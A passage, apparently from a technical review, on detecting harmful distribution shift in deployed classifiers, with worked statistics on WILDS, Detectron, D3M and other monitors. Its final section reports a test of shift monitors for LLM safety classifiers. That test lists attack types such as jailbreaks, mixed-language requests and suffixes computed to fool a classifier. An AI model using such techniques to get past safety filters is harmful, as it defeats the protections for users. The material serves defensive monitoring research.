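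The change in time of day would be easy to detect. If brightness separated day from night perfectly, the largest gap between the two brightness distributions would be about 0.5. With a large reference sample and a window of 50 photographs, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raises an alarm when the gap reaches 0.19, so it would raise one in practically every such window, even though the classifier was performing better than before.

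A shift that is harmless for one task can be harmful for another. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models were worse at drawing a box around each object in night scenes. They suggest that tail lights show that a car is present but not where its edges are. An alarm about night photographs could therefore indicate a problem for a team that needs to locate cars, but not for a team that only needs to know whether a car is present.

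Reviews gave similar results. The researchers trained one classifier on Amazon reviews from 2000 to 2013 and another on reviews from 2014 to 2018, then tested both on the later years. The one trained on earlier reviews was at most 1.1 percentage points less accurate. On Yelp, a site for reviews of local businesses, a classifier trained on reviews up to 2013 was at most 3.1 points less accurate than one trained on later reviews. A detector that learns to tell old text from new would probably notice both changes, since the later reviews would name new products and businesses.

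Chance explains most of another apparent problem in the Yelp data, the gap in accuracy between reviewers. Average accuracy for reviewers absent from the training data was 71.5%, but accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was only 56.0%. Each reviewer contributed 25 test reviews, so 56.0% means 14 correct answers. If the classifier were equally accurate for everyone, chance alone would put the 10th percentile at 60.1%, or about 15 correct answers. Some of the 18-point gap between Amazon reviewers in WILDS must also be due to chance.

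### How the selection affects tests of detectors

WILDS includes a dataset only if its shift causes a large fall in performance. This rule makes sense for a benchmark of training methods, because there must be a fall in performance for a method to reduce. But it causes a problem when researchers use the data to test detectors, as *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* does with the tumour slides.

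A detector that raises an alarm at every real change, harmful or not, would look perfect on the ten WILDS datasets, because all ten shifts come with a large loss in performance. If the four excluded shifts are added, two in driving and two over time in reviews, four of the detector's 14 alarms would be about harmless shifts, since none of those four lowers performance by more than five points. In use, the proportion could be much higher if harmless shifts are more common than harmful ones. The true ratio can't be estimated from WILDS or the excluded datasets, because neither is a random sample of the shifts that classifiers encounter.

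The shift in the tumour data is also easier to detect because Koh and colleagues tested on the fifth hospital, which they chose because its patches looked the most distinctive. A detector that catches this shift may miss a subtler one.

Chance false alarms are also hard to measure with these data. The unshifted patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, so they share each slide's staining and tissue. An ordinary week at the same hospitals would bring new slides, which vary more, so a threshold set on patches from the old slides would be too low. Shuffling individual patients from the same household gives too low a threshold for the same reason.

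### Harder cases or a worse classifier

Accuracy may fall because the new cases are harder, so a fall does not prove that a shift has made the classifier unsuitable. Koh and colleagues give the example of wheat, which grows more densely in some regions than in others. Densely packed wheat heads are difficult to pick out whatever images the model was trained on.

To separate the two explanations, write A(old, new) for the accuracy of a classifier trained on old data and tested on new data, and likewise for the other combinations. Then

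apparent fall = A(old, old) − A(old, new)

difference in difficulty = A(old, old) − A(new, new)

cost of the shift = A(new, new) − A(old, new)

and the apparent fall is the sum of the other two. Measuring the cost of the shift means testing two classifiers on the same new data, so that the difficulty of the cases is the same for both. Koh and colleagues did this where they could. They rarely had enough labelled new data to train a classifier on nothing else, so they usually mixed some into the old training data instead.

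The researchers could not do this for every dataset. The main wildlife figures compare photographs from different cameras, but several hundred cameras had been divided at random, so the two sets should be about equally difficult. The main tumour figures also compare different test data, and those hospitals could not be assumed to be equally difficult. The table shows how much the choice of comparison matters, with tumour and cell results from WILDS and three results from datasets it excluded. The protein task is to predict where a protein called MAX binds to DNA in liver cells, and it is scored by average precision. The other tasks are scored by accuracy.

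| New data | Old classifier on old data | Old classifier on new data | Classifier trained with new data, on new data | Apparent fall | Cost of the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, fifth hospital | 93.2 | 71.0 | 82.9 | 22.2 | 11.9 |
| Cells, new batches | 35.9 | 29.9 | 39.8 | 6.0 | 9.9 |
| Protein binding, liver | 68.3 | 45.0 | 57.6 | 23.3 | 12.6 |
| Amazon reviews, clothing | 75.4 | 75.2 | 83.0 | 0.2 | 7.8 |
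| Amazon reviews, pet supplies | 75.4 | 76.8 | 78.8 | −1.4 | 2.0 |

For the tumour comparison, Koh and colleagues moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides into the training data and tested both classifiers on the other nine. Adding the slide raised accuracy by 11.9 points, but the runs varied so much that the rough 95% interval is 5 to 19 points. One slide is very little training data, so the shift probably lowers accuracy by more than 11.9 points. Zheng and colleagues reached 97.3% at this hospital, which also suggests that its patches are not especially hard.

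In the protein data, nearly half of the apparent 23-point drop remained even for a model trained on liver cells. Koh and colleagues note that the liver measurements were of lower quality than many of the others. A team that attributed the whole drop to the shift would expect far too much from retraining.

The clothing reviews show the opposite error, a missed alarm. A classifier trained on reviews of books, films, household goods and electronics had almost the same accuracy on clothing reviews as on those, so tracking accuracy would have given no reason to raise an alarm. But clothing reviews are easier to rate, and a classifier trained on them was 7.8 points more accurate on them.

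Retraining did not help at all on a dataset of police records. New York police stopped hundreds of thousands of pedestrians on suspicion of carrying a weapon, under a policy that Koh and colleagues oppose as racially discriminatory. The researchers trained a classifier to predict whether a stopped person had a weapon and set its threshold to find 60% of all weapons. Of the White pedestrians it flagged, 36.2% had a weapon, compared with 18.3% of the Hispanic pedestrians and 13.5% of the Black pedestrians.

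Koh and colleagues conclude that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. Too little training data on these groups is an unlikely explanation, since Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90% of the stops. Training only on stops of Black pedestrians, with the same amount of data, lowered the figure for that group from 13.5% to 13.1%. Training only on stops in the Bronx, the borough with the lowest figure, lowered it from 7.5% to 7.4%.

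Differences in prevalence probably also explain much of the gap. Among people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon, Black people were one-fifth as likely as White people to have one. If the classifier had the same true and false positive rates for both groups, that difference alone would lower the share of correct flags from 36% to about 10%. More training data from the same records cannot change how often the police stopped people who had no weapon.

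An alarm about falling accuracy can therefore be correct even when retraining, the usual response, would not help. If the new cases are harder, accuracy may fall by more than the team tolerates, which makes the shift harmful, even though the classifier is already about as good as the inputs allow. To check whether retraining helps, the team can label recent cases, retrain a copy of the classifier with some of them and compare both versions on the rest. Suppose the two versions disagree on 60 of 400 test cases, with the retrained one right on 40 of those and the old one on 20. Retraining has then raised accuracy by five percentage points, about 2.6 standard errors, so it is worthwhile.

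If the retrained version does no better, the team could look for more informative inputs or send the hard cases to staff, but it should not conclude too quickly that those cases are impossible to classify. At the fifth hospital, adding one slide brought accuracy to 82.9%. Better features and a different classifier later removed most of the remaining mistakes, so most of them did not come from tissue that was impossible to classify.

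## Telling harmful shift from harmless shift

A team can always check whether a shift is harmful by labelling recent cases, but this is expensive if most alarms are about harmless shifts. Several methods are therefore designed to raise an alarm only when a shift is likely to be harmful. Unlabelled data alone cannot determine a classifier's accuracy, so each method needs either some labels or an extra assumption. If a method relies on an assumption, its guarantee about false alarms is only as reliable as that assumption.

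### Classifiers that agree on old data and disagree on new

Suppose a hospital's classifier flags patients whose marker level is above 10, and nearly everyone in its training data was under 50. A second classifier uses the same cut-off for people under 50 but a cut-off of 14 for older people. Both do equally well on the old data. If the new patients are mostly over 70, the two classifiers disagree about the older ones with a level between 10 and 14, and we can't tell from the old data which is right.

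Detectron, which Tom Ginsberg, Zhongyuan Liang and Rahul Krishnan published in 2023, searches for such a second classifier:

1. Train a new classifier to match the deployed one's performance on the training data while contradicting it on the cases in the window.
2. Measure how often the two disagree on the window.
3. Do the same with unshifted windows to learn the normal rate of disagreement, and raise an alarm if the new rate is unusually high.

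The method needs the training data for as long as monitoring continues, and it has to train a network for every window. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, removed both requirements. Their monitor, D3M, replaces the classifier's last layer with one that produces a range of plausible outputs for each case. From these it draws 5,000 alternative sets of answers for a window and records the highest rate of disagreement with the deployed classifier:

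φ = max over k of (share of cases in the window where answer set k differs from the classifier's answers)

Before deployment, the software computes φ for 1,000 windows drawn from normal held-out data. For a 10% false alarm rate, it raises an alarm when a new window's φ is above the 90th percentile of those values.

Nguyen and colleagues tested several detectors at that level on data known to lower accuracy. The table gives the percentage of windows in which each detector raised an alarm. The photographs are a new collection made to resemble CIFAR-10, and the tumour images come from WILDS.

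| New data | Cases per window | Test on the classifier's outputs | Detectron | D3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour images, new hospital | 10 | 16 | 97 | 89 |
| Tumour images, new hospital | 50 | 87 | 96 | 99 |
| Heart patients, other hospitals | 10 | 13 | 24 | 38 |
| Heart patients, other hospitals | 50 | 46 | 82 | 69 |
| Photographs, new collection | 10 | 7 | 37 | 40 |
| Photographs, new collection | 50 | 12 | 83 | 74 |

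With windows of 200 cases, D3M caught at least 99% of the shifts in each of the three datasets. Its results on small windows are less dependable. On the heart data with 50 cases, the detection rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across training runs.

The table also overstates D3M's performance. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings partly by how well it detected these same shifts, which a hospital could not do for a shift that has not happened yet. They also counted only runs with a false alarm rate below 10% on normal data, and repeated the training until they had ten such runs. A hospital can do something similar by checking the false alarm rate on fresh normal data and retraining the monitor if the rate is too high.

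Nguyen and colleagues ran the most useful test for false alarms, using records of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals. They trained a classifier on admissions up to mid-2017 to predict death within 14 days from about 900 features, then ran the monitors on each half-year from 2018 to 2021, in windows of 200 patients. The classifier's performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with the other detectors. In a second test, they trained a classifier on patients aged 18 to 52 and gradually mixed in patients over 85. Performance fell clearly, and all the methods detected the drop. It was easy to detect because 7.8% of the older group died, compared with 0.8% of the younger one.

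### What disagreement guarantees

Nguyen and colleagues prove a limit on false alarms for an idealised version of D3M that searches every classifier with a low enough error on the old data. The proof covers two classes and assumes that the correct label for each input stays the same. If the chosen false alarm rate is α, the actual rate is at most

α + (1 − α) · O(exp(−nε₀² + d))

where n is the number of training cases, d measures how flexible the classifiers are, and ε₀ is a safety margin on their error. The extra term is tiny for a simple classifier with plenty of data. For a large neural network, d can easily exceed nε₀², and the bound is then useless.

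The proof also defines a shift as harmful if some classifier that does well on the old data disagrees with the deployed one more often on the new data than on the old. In the hospital example, the shift to older patients is harmful by this definition even if 10 is the right cut-off at every age and the deployed classifier makes no mistakes. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, describe the same failure with a perfect classifier whose inputs move into a region the training data did not cover.

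Nguyen and colleagues try to close this gap by proving that the two meanings of harm coincide if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the classifier's old error rate and κ is a limit on how much the share of any set of cases can differ between the old and new data. This condition never holds when there is a shift, because the cases on which two classifiers disagree are one such set, so disagreement can rise by at most κ. The result therefore gives no protection against alarms like the one about older patients.

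Monitoring disagreement can also miss a harmful shift. If classifiers that fit the old data already disagree widely on it, they may disagree no more on the new data. The idealised monitor then detects the shift hardly more often than it raises a false alarm. This is less likely when the deployed classifier is more accurate, because fewer other classifiers match it.

The practical version of D3M also departs from the theory by drawing each case's alternative answer at random from the predicted probabilities, without checking that a set of answers comes from a classifier that does well on old data. At the setting used for the hospital records, the chance that an alternative answer differs from the classifier's own is exactly one minus the classifier's confidence. Average disagreement is therefore one minus average confidence, and taking the maximum over 5,000 draws mostly adds an allowance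 for chance. In practice, D3M is close to a monitor of average confidence with a well-chosen threshold, so it should also miss mistakes that the classifier makes confidently.

Amoukou and colleagues measured Detectron's false alarms on US health survey data with 1,700 simulated streams, in which any shift began after the first 1,300 cases. Before any shift, Detectron raised an alarm in 1,126 streams after 100 cases and in 1,493 after 1,000. With 2,000 cases or more, it caught at least 96% of harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. About 40% of the shifts in this dataset were harmful, so a detector that raised an alarm every time would have had about the same share of false alarms.

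These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and they don't show that Detectron always behaves this way. Alarms in two thirds of unshifted streams suggest that its threshold was wrong for this setup, or that the early cases already differed from its training data. A team considering Detectron should first run it on windows of its own normal data.

### Asking for proof that accuracy has held up

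The detectors described so far assume there is no problem until the data suggest otherwise. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) develops a filter that starts from the opposite assumption, that accuracy on a user's data has fallen by more than a margin m. The filter declares the classifier suitable only if the data contradict this assumption.

The filter computes 12 numbers from the classifier's output for each case, such as its top probability and the gap between its two highest scores. A logistic regression, fitted to separate labelled cases, turns these into a probability that the classifier's answer is correct. The filter averages the probabilities over the test data and over the user's unlabelled data, then tests the hypothesis

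average on user data < average on test data − m

If it can reject this hypothesis at the 5% level, the verdict is "suitable". Otherwise the verdict is "inconclusive", which may mean that accuracy has fallen or that there are too few cases to tell.

The 5% therefore limits how often the filter wrongly approves a damaged classifier, not how often it raises a false alarm. Suppose nothing has changed, the margin is five points, the test set is large, and the estimated probabilities have a standard deviation of 20 points. A window of 400 cases then almost always gets the verdict "suitable". With 100 cases, about 20% of unchanged windows are inconclusive, and with 50 cases, about 45% are. If the margin is zero, 95% are inconclusive at any window size. A team that treats every inconclusive verdict as an alarm has to account for these rates when choosing the window size and margin.

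Pouget and colleagues tested the filter on three WILDS datasets with a margin of zero. The table shows how often the filter's verdict agreed with the actual accuracies, and how often it approved a classifier that was less accurate on the user's data.

| Task | User data | Correct verdicts | Wrong approvals among worse cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images | Same years as training | 81.8% | 2.7% |
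| Land use in satellite images | Later years | 91.9% | 1.8% |
| Genetic treatment of cells | Same batches as training | 100% | 0% |
| Genetic treatment of cells | New batches | 97.5% | 3.1% |
| Toxic online comments | Same source as training | 93.3% | 0.2% |

On the satellite images, the filter never approved a classifier whose accuracy was more than three points lower on the user's data. When accuracy was more than three points higher, it approved at least 80% of cases, but it approved all of them only when the gain exceeded six points. These results come from nearly 29,000 comparisons, but those comparisons share only 46 different sets of user data and three trained models, so the results are less certain than results from that many independent comparisons.

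The 5% limit requires that the estimated accuracies be right on both datasets, or wrong by known amounts. If Δ is the estimated accuracy minus the true one, the filter has to use a corrected margin:

m′ = m + Δ(test) − Δ(user)

Suppose a classifier's true and estimated accuracy are both 92% on the test data, but on the user's data the true figure is 80% and the estimate is 88%. With a margin of five points, the estimate only has to exceed 87%, so given enough cases the filter wrongly approves the classifier. The corrected margin adds the overestimate on the test data (0 points) and subtracts the overestimate on the user's data (8 points), which gives 5 + 0 − 8 = −3 points. The estimate would then have to reach 95%, so the filter correctly withholds approval.

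To measure Δ(user), the team needs labels from the user's data, and it can already tell from those labels that accuracy is about 80%. The correction saves work only if the same bias persists in later windows, which the team cannot assume after a new shift. With 100 labels, Δ(user) also has a standard error of about four points, which the test does not account for. Pouget and colleagues did not apply the correction in their main experiments, and they warn that the filter is not designed for label shift.

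### Predicting which answers are wrong

Amoukou and colleagues combine a model of the classifier's mistakes with the sequential bounds that Podkopaev and Ramdas used for labelled data. The model predicts the size of the classifier's error on each input. These predictions may be poor, so the monitor uses them only to separate likely large errors from the rest. On labelled reference cases, the monitor chooses the cut-off that catches the most large errors while keeping false discoveries (flagged cases where the error was small) to at most 20% of the cases it flags.

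Suppose the classifier makes large errors on 8% of reference cases. The second model flags 7% of these cases, made up of 6% that are large errors and 1% that are false discoveries. Later it flags 17% of new cases. If false discoveries are still no more than 1% of all cases, at least 16% of the new cases are large errors, twice the reference rate. The monitor computes the sequential lower bound for this figure and compares the bound with the reference rate plus a tolerance.

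The chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level as long as the average rate of false discoveries since monitoring began never exceeds the rate in the reference data. This assumption fails if the second model flags many patients from a new group that the classifier handles well. False discoveries might then make up 11 points of the 17% flagged, and the alarm would be false because the true error rate is still 8%.

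In the experiments by Amoukou and colleagues, the assumption held only about half the time. When it failed, false discoveries usually rose by less than one percentage point, so a tolerance of a few points would cover most failures. Without labels, however, a team cannot tell whether its own case exceeds that tolerance.

The main results come from a more sensitive version, which compares the estimated 16% with the six percentage points of errors that the second model used to catch, instead of the full 8%. This version's guarantee covers only errors that the second model catches. If that model starts catching all the errors instead of three quarters, the monitor can raise an alarm even though the classifier is no worse.

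To create shifts, Amoukou and colleagues removed part of the training data from four tables of records, including credit applications and health surveys, and gradually brought the missing cases back during monitoring. The second model explained only 10% to 26% of the variation in errors, yet the monitor caught 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor that averaged the predicted errors caught 67%, with 41% of alarms false. The comparison is not quite even, because the researchers judged each monitor against a version of itself that used true labels. Those versions classed 41% of shifts as harmful for the main monitor but only 17% for the simpler one, which therefore had more chances to raise a false alarm.

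Real differences between places and years were harder to detect. The researchers trained a classifier in each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states from 2014 to 2018. The new monitor caught 48% of harmful shifts, while the simpler one caught 1%. About 2% of the new monitor's alarms were false, and on average its alarms came about 430 records after the shift began. In the comparison with Detectron on health data, the new monitor caught fewer harmful shifts in the longest streams (74%, compared with Detectron's 98%), but its alarms were more reliable, with only 4% false.

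This is a reasonable trade-off for a team that already gets too many alarms. The monitor still cannot detect a concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because the second model uses only inputs.

### Correcting model-made labels with a few true ones

If a team can label a few cases in every round, it can drop the assumption about how errors look. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* has another model, such as a large language model, label the remaining cases, and uses the true labels to measure that model's bias. In its simplest form,

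estimated error rate = A + (B − C)

where A is the error rate on unlabelled cases according to the model-made labels, B is the true error rate on the labelled cases, and C is the error rate on those same cases according to the model-made labels.

Suppose the model-made labels imply that the classifier is wrong on 8% of 2,000 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, they imply 9%, but the true figure is 15%. The corrected estimate is 8 + (15 − 9), or 14%. It is right on average even if the model-made labels are bad, because the difference in parentheses measures their bias and adding it removes that bias.

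Bad model-made labels still make the estimate less precise. If the classifier's true error rate is 15%, 100 true labels alone give a standard error of 3.6 points. Suppose the model-made labels correctly show in 95% of cases whether the classifier was right, and their mistakes go equally in both directions. Adding them then reduces the standard error to 2.4 points, about what 226 true labels alone would give. If they are correct in only 80% of cases, the standard error rises to 4.5 points, and the team would do better without them. The full method therefore multiplies A and C by a weight η, which it adjusts using earlier rounds. When η is zero, the estimate uses only the true labels.

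The deployed classifier is a poor choice for making the labels. Its labels would always match its own predictions, so if the monitor counts mistakes, A and C are both zero and the extra cases add no information. The labels have to come from a model whose mistakes differ from the classifier's.

The monitor uses these estimates in the same kind of sequential bound as fully labelled monitoring, which limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, whatever the quality of the model-made labels. The guarantee requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of each round, so it would fail if, for example, a hospital labelled only the patients who returned for a follow-up. Like other monitors that track an average since the start, this one responds slowly to harm that begins late. The researchers tested it on image classification, on a language model judged by another language model, and on a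 telecommunications task. They report that it detected harm earlier and more accurately than existing monitors, both with and without labels.

### Labelling a random sample after an alarm

A team without a steady supply of labels can wait for an alarm and then label a random sample. This is the most direct way to check for damage, and often takes fewer labels than people expect. Let p₀ be the normal accuracy and p₁ the lower accuracy that the team wants to detect. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of labels is about

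n = [(1.645 · √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

With p₀ = 92% and p₁ = 85%, the numerator is 0.446 + 0.301 = 0.747. Dividing by 0.07 and squaring gives 114 labels. The formula is approximate because the number of mistakes must be whole. If the team confirms damage when it finds at least 15 mistakes in 114 cases, it will wrongly confirm damage about 4% of the time when accuracy is still 92%, and detect a fall to 85% about 75% of the time.

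The number of labels needed to detect a fall in accuracy depends mostly on the size of the fall. Detecting a fall from 92% to 90% takes 1,221 labels, a fall to 87% takes 213, a fall to 80% takes 43, and a fall to 70% takes 15.

This test shows only that accuracy is below 92%. If the team tolerates a loss of five points, it has to show that accuracy is below 87%, which takes more labels. Distinguishing 80% from 87% requires 162 labels, and distinguishing 85% from 87% requires about 1,800. A team should therefore decide before labelling whether it wants evidence of any loss or of a loss that exceeds its tolerance.

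Even the simpler check removes most false alarms. In the earlier example, harmful shifts occur in 2% of weeks and harmless ones in 10%. The detector catches 90% of both and raises chance alarms in 5% of the remaining weeks, so only 12% of its alarms indicate harm. Suppose the team labels 114 cases after each alarm, and this check confirms 80% of the alarms caused by harmful shifts and 5% of the others. Then 68% of confirmed alarms indicate harm. Because alarms occur in about 15% of weeks, the check requires around 900 labels a year, compared with about 5,900 if the team ran it every week.

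Checking labels after each alarm lowers power. The detector catches 90% of harmful weeks and the label check confirms 80% of those, so only 72% of harmful weeks lead to a confirmed alarm. Labelling only after alarms also cannot reveal damage that the detector missed. Labelling a few random examples each week, even without an alarm, would guard against that.

An alarm based on low confidence may occur because one week's patients were, by chance, unusually hard to classify. A sample from that week will then show reduced accuracy even though the population has not changed. Sampling from patients who arrive after the alarm avoids this but adds further delay.

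### Why the oddest cases give the wrong accuracy

Finding out what kind of mistake the classifier makes can take far fewer labels if the team labels only the inputs that look least like the old ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 new patients have odd inputs, and the classifier is right on 60% of them and 94% of the other 900. To find 20 mistakes, the team would have to label about 50 odd cases or about 213 random ones.

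Accuracy on the odd cases alone, however, is a biased estimate of overall accuracy. It is 60%, while overall accuracy is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 94%, or 90.6%. A team that compared the 60% with a normal accuracy of 92% would wrongly conclude that the classifier's accuracy had fallen sharply. The team could also miss a real drop. If accuracy on the ordinary patients fell from 94% to 84%, overall accuracy would fall to 81.6%, but accuracy on the odd cases would still be 60%.

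The team can remove the bias by labelling both odd and ordinary patients and weighting each group's result by its share of all patients. The standard error then depends on how the labels are split. With 100 labels, a purely random sample has a standard error of 2.9 points. Labelling 50 odd and 50 ordinary patients raises it to 3.1, because half the labels go to a tenth of the patients. Labelling 19 odd and 81 ordinary patients lowers it to 2.6. Focusing on odd cases therefore does little for the accuracy estimate and is mainly useful for diagnosis.

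### A changed population or a broken pipeline

The team cannot tell what to fix from a confirmed loss of accuracy alone. Suppose the share of high blood markers at the hospital falls from 17% to 11.9%. Fewer patients may be ill, or a faulty link to the laboratory may be losing 30% of the results, which the software then records as normal.

| Per 1,000 patients | Before | Fewer ill patients | Lost laboratory results |
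|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 170 | 119 | 119 |
| Ill | 100 | 27 | 100 |
| Ill but missed | 20 | 5 | 44 |
| Healthy but flagged | 90 | 97 | 63 |
| Total mistakes | 110 | 103 | 107 |

The classifier makes slightly fewer mistakes in both cases, so a monitor of overall accuracy would raise no alarm. But the lost results cause the classifier to miss more than twice as many ill patients.

The two causes need different responses. If fewer patients are ill, the hospital can correct the classifier's probabilities for the new prevalence. If results are missing, it should repair the link and run the classifier again for the affected patients. Retraining on the faulty records would be a mistake, because the new classifier would treat a normal marker as weaker evidence of health, which would be wrong once the link was repaired.

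Leest and colleagues, in their work on counterfactual model testing, use records from the data pipeline to distinguish changes in the pipeline from changes in the population. Many pipelines log whether each record's lookup succeeded, when a value was last updated, and which version of the software computed it. At the hospital, this log would identify the 70% of patients whose results arrived. If 17% of those patients still have high markers and the losses were random, the population has not changed.

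The method then reproduces the current conditions on old labelled data. It imposes the observed fault on the old records, for instance by setting 30% of markers to normal, and reweights the records to match the current population, using only columns that the fault did not affect. Running the classifier on the result gives an estimate of its current performance. To find out whether a repair is worthwhile, the method runs the test again with one fault removed:

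gain from repair = performance with that fault repaired − current performance

Both terms use the current population and leave every other fault unrepaired, because the same repair may help one group of patients more than another.

Correcting for only one cause of shift can give a worse estimate of performance than assuming performance hasn't changed. Standard reweighting, which assumes the population has changed, gave poor estimates for the music service after a failed database operation. Optimal transport assumes instead that only the way the data is recorded has changed. Its estimate of the F1 score was off by 0.05 after the database failure, but by 0.41 when people were actually listening less. When both happened together, reweighting was off by 0.11 and optimal transport by 0.36, while assuming no change in performance was off by 0.06.

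Reproducing both causes usually gave more accurate F1 estimates. On 12 benchmark datasets with simulated missing values, the average error was 2.6 points, compared with 4.0 for reweighting alone and 4.8 for assuming no change. On the music data, the errors were 6.8, 9.9 and 11.2 points, so even the best estimate was too inaccurate to justify an alarm at a five-point tolerance. For loan defaults with missing values, assuming no change was slightly more accurate than reproducing both causes.

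The estimates may be more useful for deciding what to repair first. Leest and colleagues followed the music service's classifier through 12 weeks with five simulated faults. In week 6, user-profile lookups failed for many subscribers, but repairing them would have gained little, and an error in how payment methods were coded did more damage. In week 9, the method correctly ranked a fault in currency units as the most important. Without reweighting for the current population, the estimated benefit of that repair was slightly negative. In week 12, refreshing out-of-date activity data would have lowered the F1 score, so a fault that sets off a data-quality alarm can be harmless.

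These tests assumed that the pipeline records identified each fault correctly. When the researchers left some faults unidentified, the estimates were less accurate but still useful. The method failed in week 8, when performance dropped sharply for a reason unrelated to the simulated faults. The share of subscribers leaving had almost doubled in a week, and neither the pipeline records nor the reweighted inputs accounted for the drop in performance. Labels at that service take 37 days to arrive, so a team relying on the estimate would not have learned of the drop for more than a month.

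## Testing a detector before relying on it

A team can test a detector on past or simulated data where it already knows what changed, when, and whether the classifier got worse. Many published tests show only that a detector reacts to a large shift, so a reader cannot tell how many alarms it would raise in an ordinary month.

### A test protocol

To test a monitor for its pneumonia classifier, the hospital should start by replaying past X-rays in their original order from a period when the classifier was working. The X-rays should cover all its sites, scanners and seasons. The hospital should leave out any that it used to set the threshold, because a threshold usually performs better on those than on new ones.

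The hospital also needs test streams with real shifts that don't reduce accuracy, such as a switch between two scanners on which the classifier is equally accurate. Alarms on these streams show how often staff would investigate for nothing. Benchmarks such as WILDS cannot supply these streams, because WILDS includes only shifts that caused a large drop in performance.

Anyone testing a detector has to choose a measure of harm beforehand, because different measures can give different results. When Badea and colleagues applied 30 image changes to two chest X-ray classifiers, expected calibration error rose in 38 of the 60 combinations and fell in the other 22. The change in average probability best predicted a worse Brier score, but a feature test best predicted a loss in the ability to rank patients by risk.

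The test should include harmful shifts of several sizes, because almost any detector catches a large one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* simulated 60 days of monitoring at 100 images a day, with changes such as children's chest X-rays in place of adults'. A monitor that catches this change could still miss a switch to a new scanner. The hospital should grade its test shifts by how much accuracy the classifier loses, for instance 5, 10 and 20 points, because changes that look mild to a person can reduce accuracy the most.

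Finally, the shifts should start in different ways. If only a share m of the new cases has shifted and the rest are normal, the largest gap between the cumulative distributions shrinks in proportion:

D(mixed) = m × D(full shift)

With a threshold of 0.2 and a full gap of 0.8, the monitor will not alarm reliably until more than a quarter of the window has shifted. A gradual change, or one that affects a single site, may stay below that level for weeks.

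### What to report

The hospital should report false alarms per year of normal traffic, because a rate per test means little without the number of tests. It should measure delay from the start of the shift, including the time needed to fill a window. An average delay leaves out the shifts the monitor missed, so the hospital should also report the share of shifts the monitor caught within a useful time, such as 30 days.

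Detection rates are comparable only at the same false alarm rate, since any detector catches more shifts with a looser threshold. The hospital should set every candidate to the same false alarm rate on normal traffic before comparing detection rates.

The share of alarms that indicate harm depends on how common each kind of shift is in use. If harmful shifts occur in a share h of weeks and harmless ones in a share b, and the detector alarms with probability p_h, p_b and α in harmful, harmless and unchanged weeks, then

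share of alarms that are harmful = h·p_h / [h·p_h + b·p_b + (1 − h − b)·α]

The earlier detector catches 90% of both kinds of shift and has a 5% false alarm rate. Harmful shifts caused 12% of its alarms when they occurred in 2% of weeks and harmless shifts in 10%. In a test with equal numbers of harmful, harmless and unchanged streams, that share would be 49%. A team should put its own estimates of h and b into the formula instead of quoting the share from the test.

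### How many runs a test needs

If a detector's false alarm rate is r, the chance of no false alarms in n independent runs is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a rate of 5% and 60 runs, this is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. Zero false alarms in 60 runs therefore show only that the rate is probably below about 5%.

To measure a rate r to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, a team needs about

n = 1.96² · r(1 − r) / d²

runs, which is about 460 for a rate of 5% and a margin of two points.

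| Aim | Independent runs |
|---|---|
| Show that the false alarm rate is below 5%, if no run alarms | 60 |
| Show that it is below 1%, if no run alarms | 300 |
| Measure a 5% rate to within 2 points | 460 |
| Measure a 1% rate to within half a point | 1,520 |
| Distinguish a 5% rate from a 10% rate in two detectors, with 80% power | 435 for each |
| Measure an 80% detection rate to within 10 points | 62 |

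Published tests often have fewer runs. Badea and colleagues ran each of their tests on 30 unaltered windows that crossed the same boundary between datasets as the shifted windows. Two alarms in 30 runs give a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 22% for the false alarm rate, so the result is consistent with the intended rate of 5% but also with a rate of 20%.

A hospital that checks weekly would need almost nine years of records to get 460 separate windows. One year gives 52, enough to estimate a 5% false alarm rate to within about six percentage points. If replaying a year of records produces three false alarms, the long-run average could be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 a year. Drawing more windows from the same year would not show how much years differ. Records from similar hospitals can help more, if their normal variation is comparable.

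### A test with 800 runs

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) paired every test of a shift with a stream that had no shift. Safety classifiers screen messages to a language model by scoring how likely each one is to be harmful. Leong tested two small networks, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two language models about 100 times larger, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma.

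Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five collections:

- paraphrases of harmful requests
- requests that mix languages
- harmful passages inside long texts
- jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules
- requests with endings computed to fool a classifier

The monitor used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200 in the stream. Four classifiers, five shifts, two window sizes and 20 repeats made 800 runs.

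The detector made valid detections in 694 of the 800 shifted streams, or 86.8%. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800, so counting alarms alone would have given a detection rate of 100%. The other 106 runs failed because of false alarms, not missed shifts. In 68 runs the first alarm came before the shift, and in 45 the paired stream without a shift also raised an alarm, with 7 runs having both faults.

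The average delay was 40 prompts with the smaller window and 46 with the larger, but it varied widely between pairings of classifier and shift. Llama Guard's monitor took 28 prompts to detect the computed endings and 94 to detect mixed languages, while DeBERTa's took 37 and 32. The delay measured on one classifier is therefore a poor predictor of the delay on another.

#### How reliable the false alarm rates are

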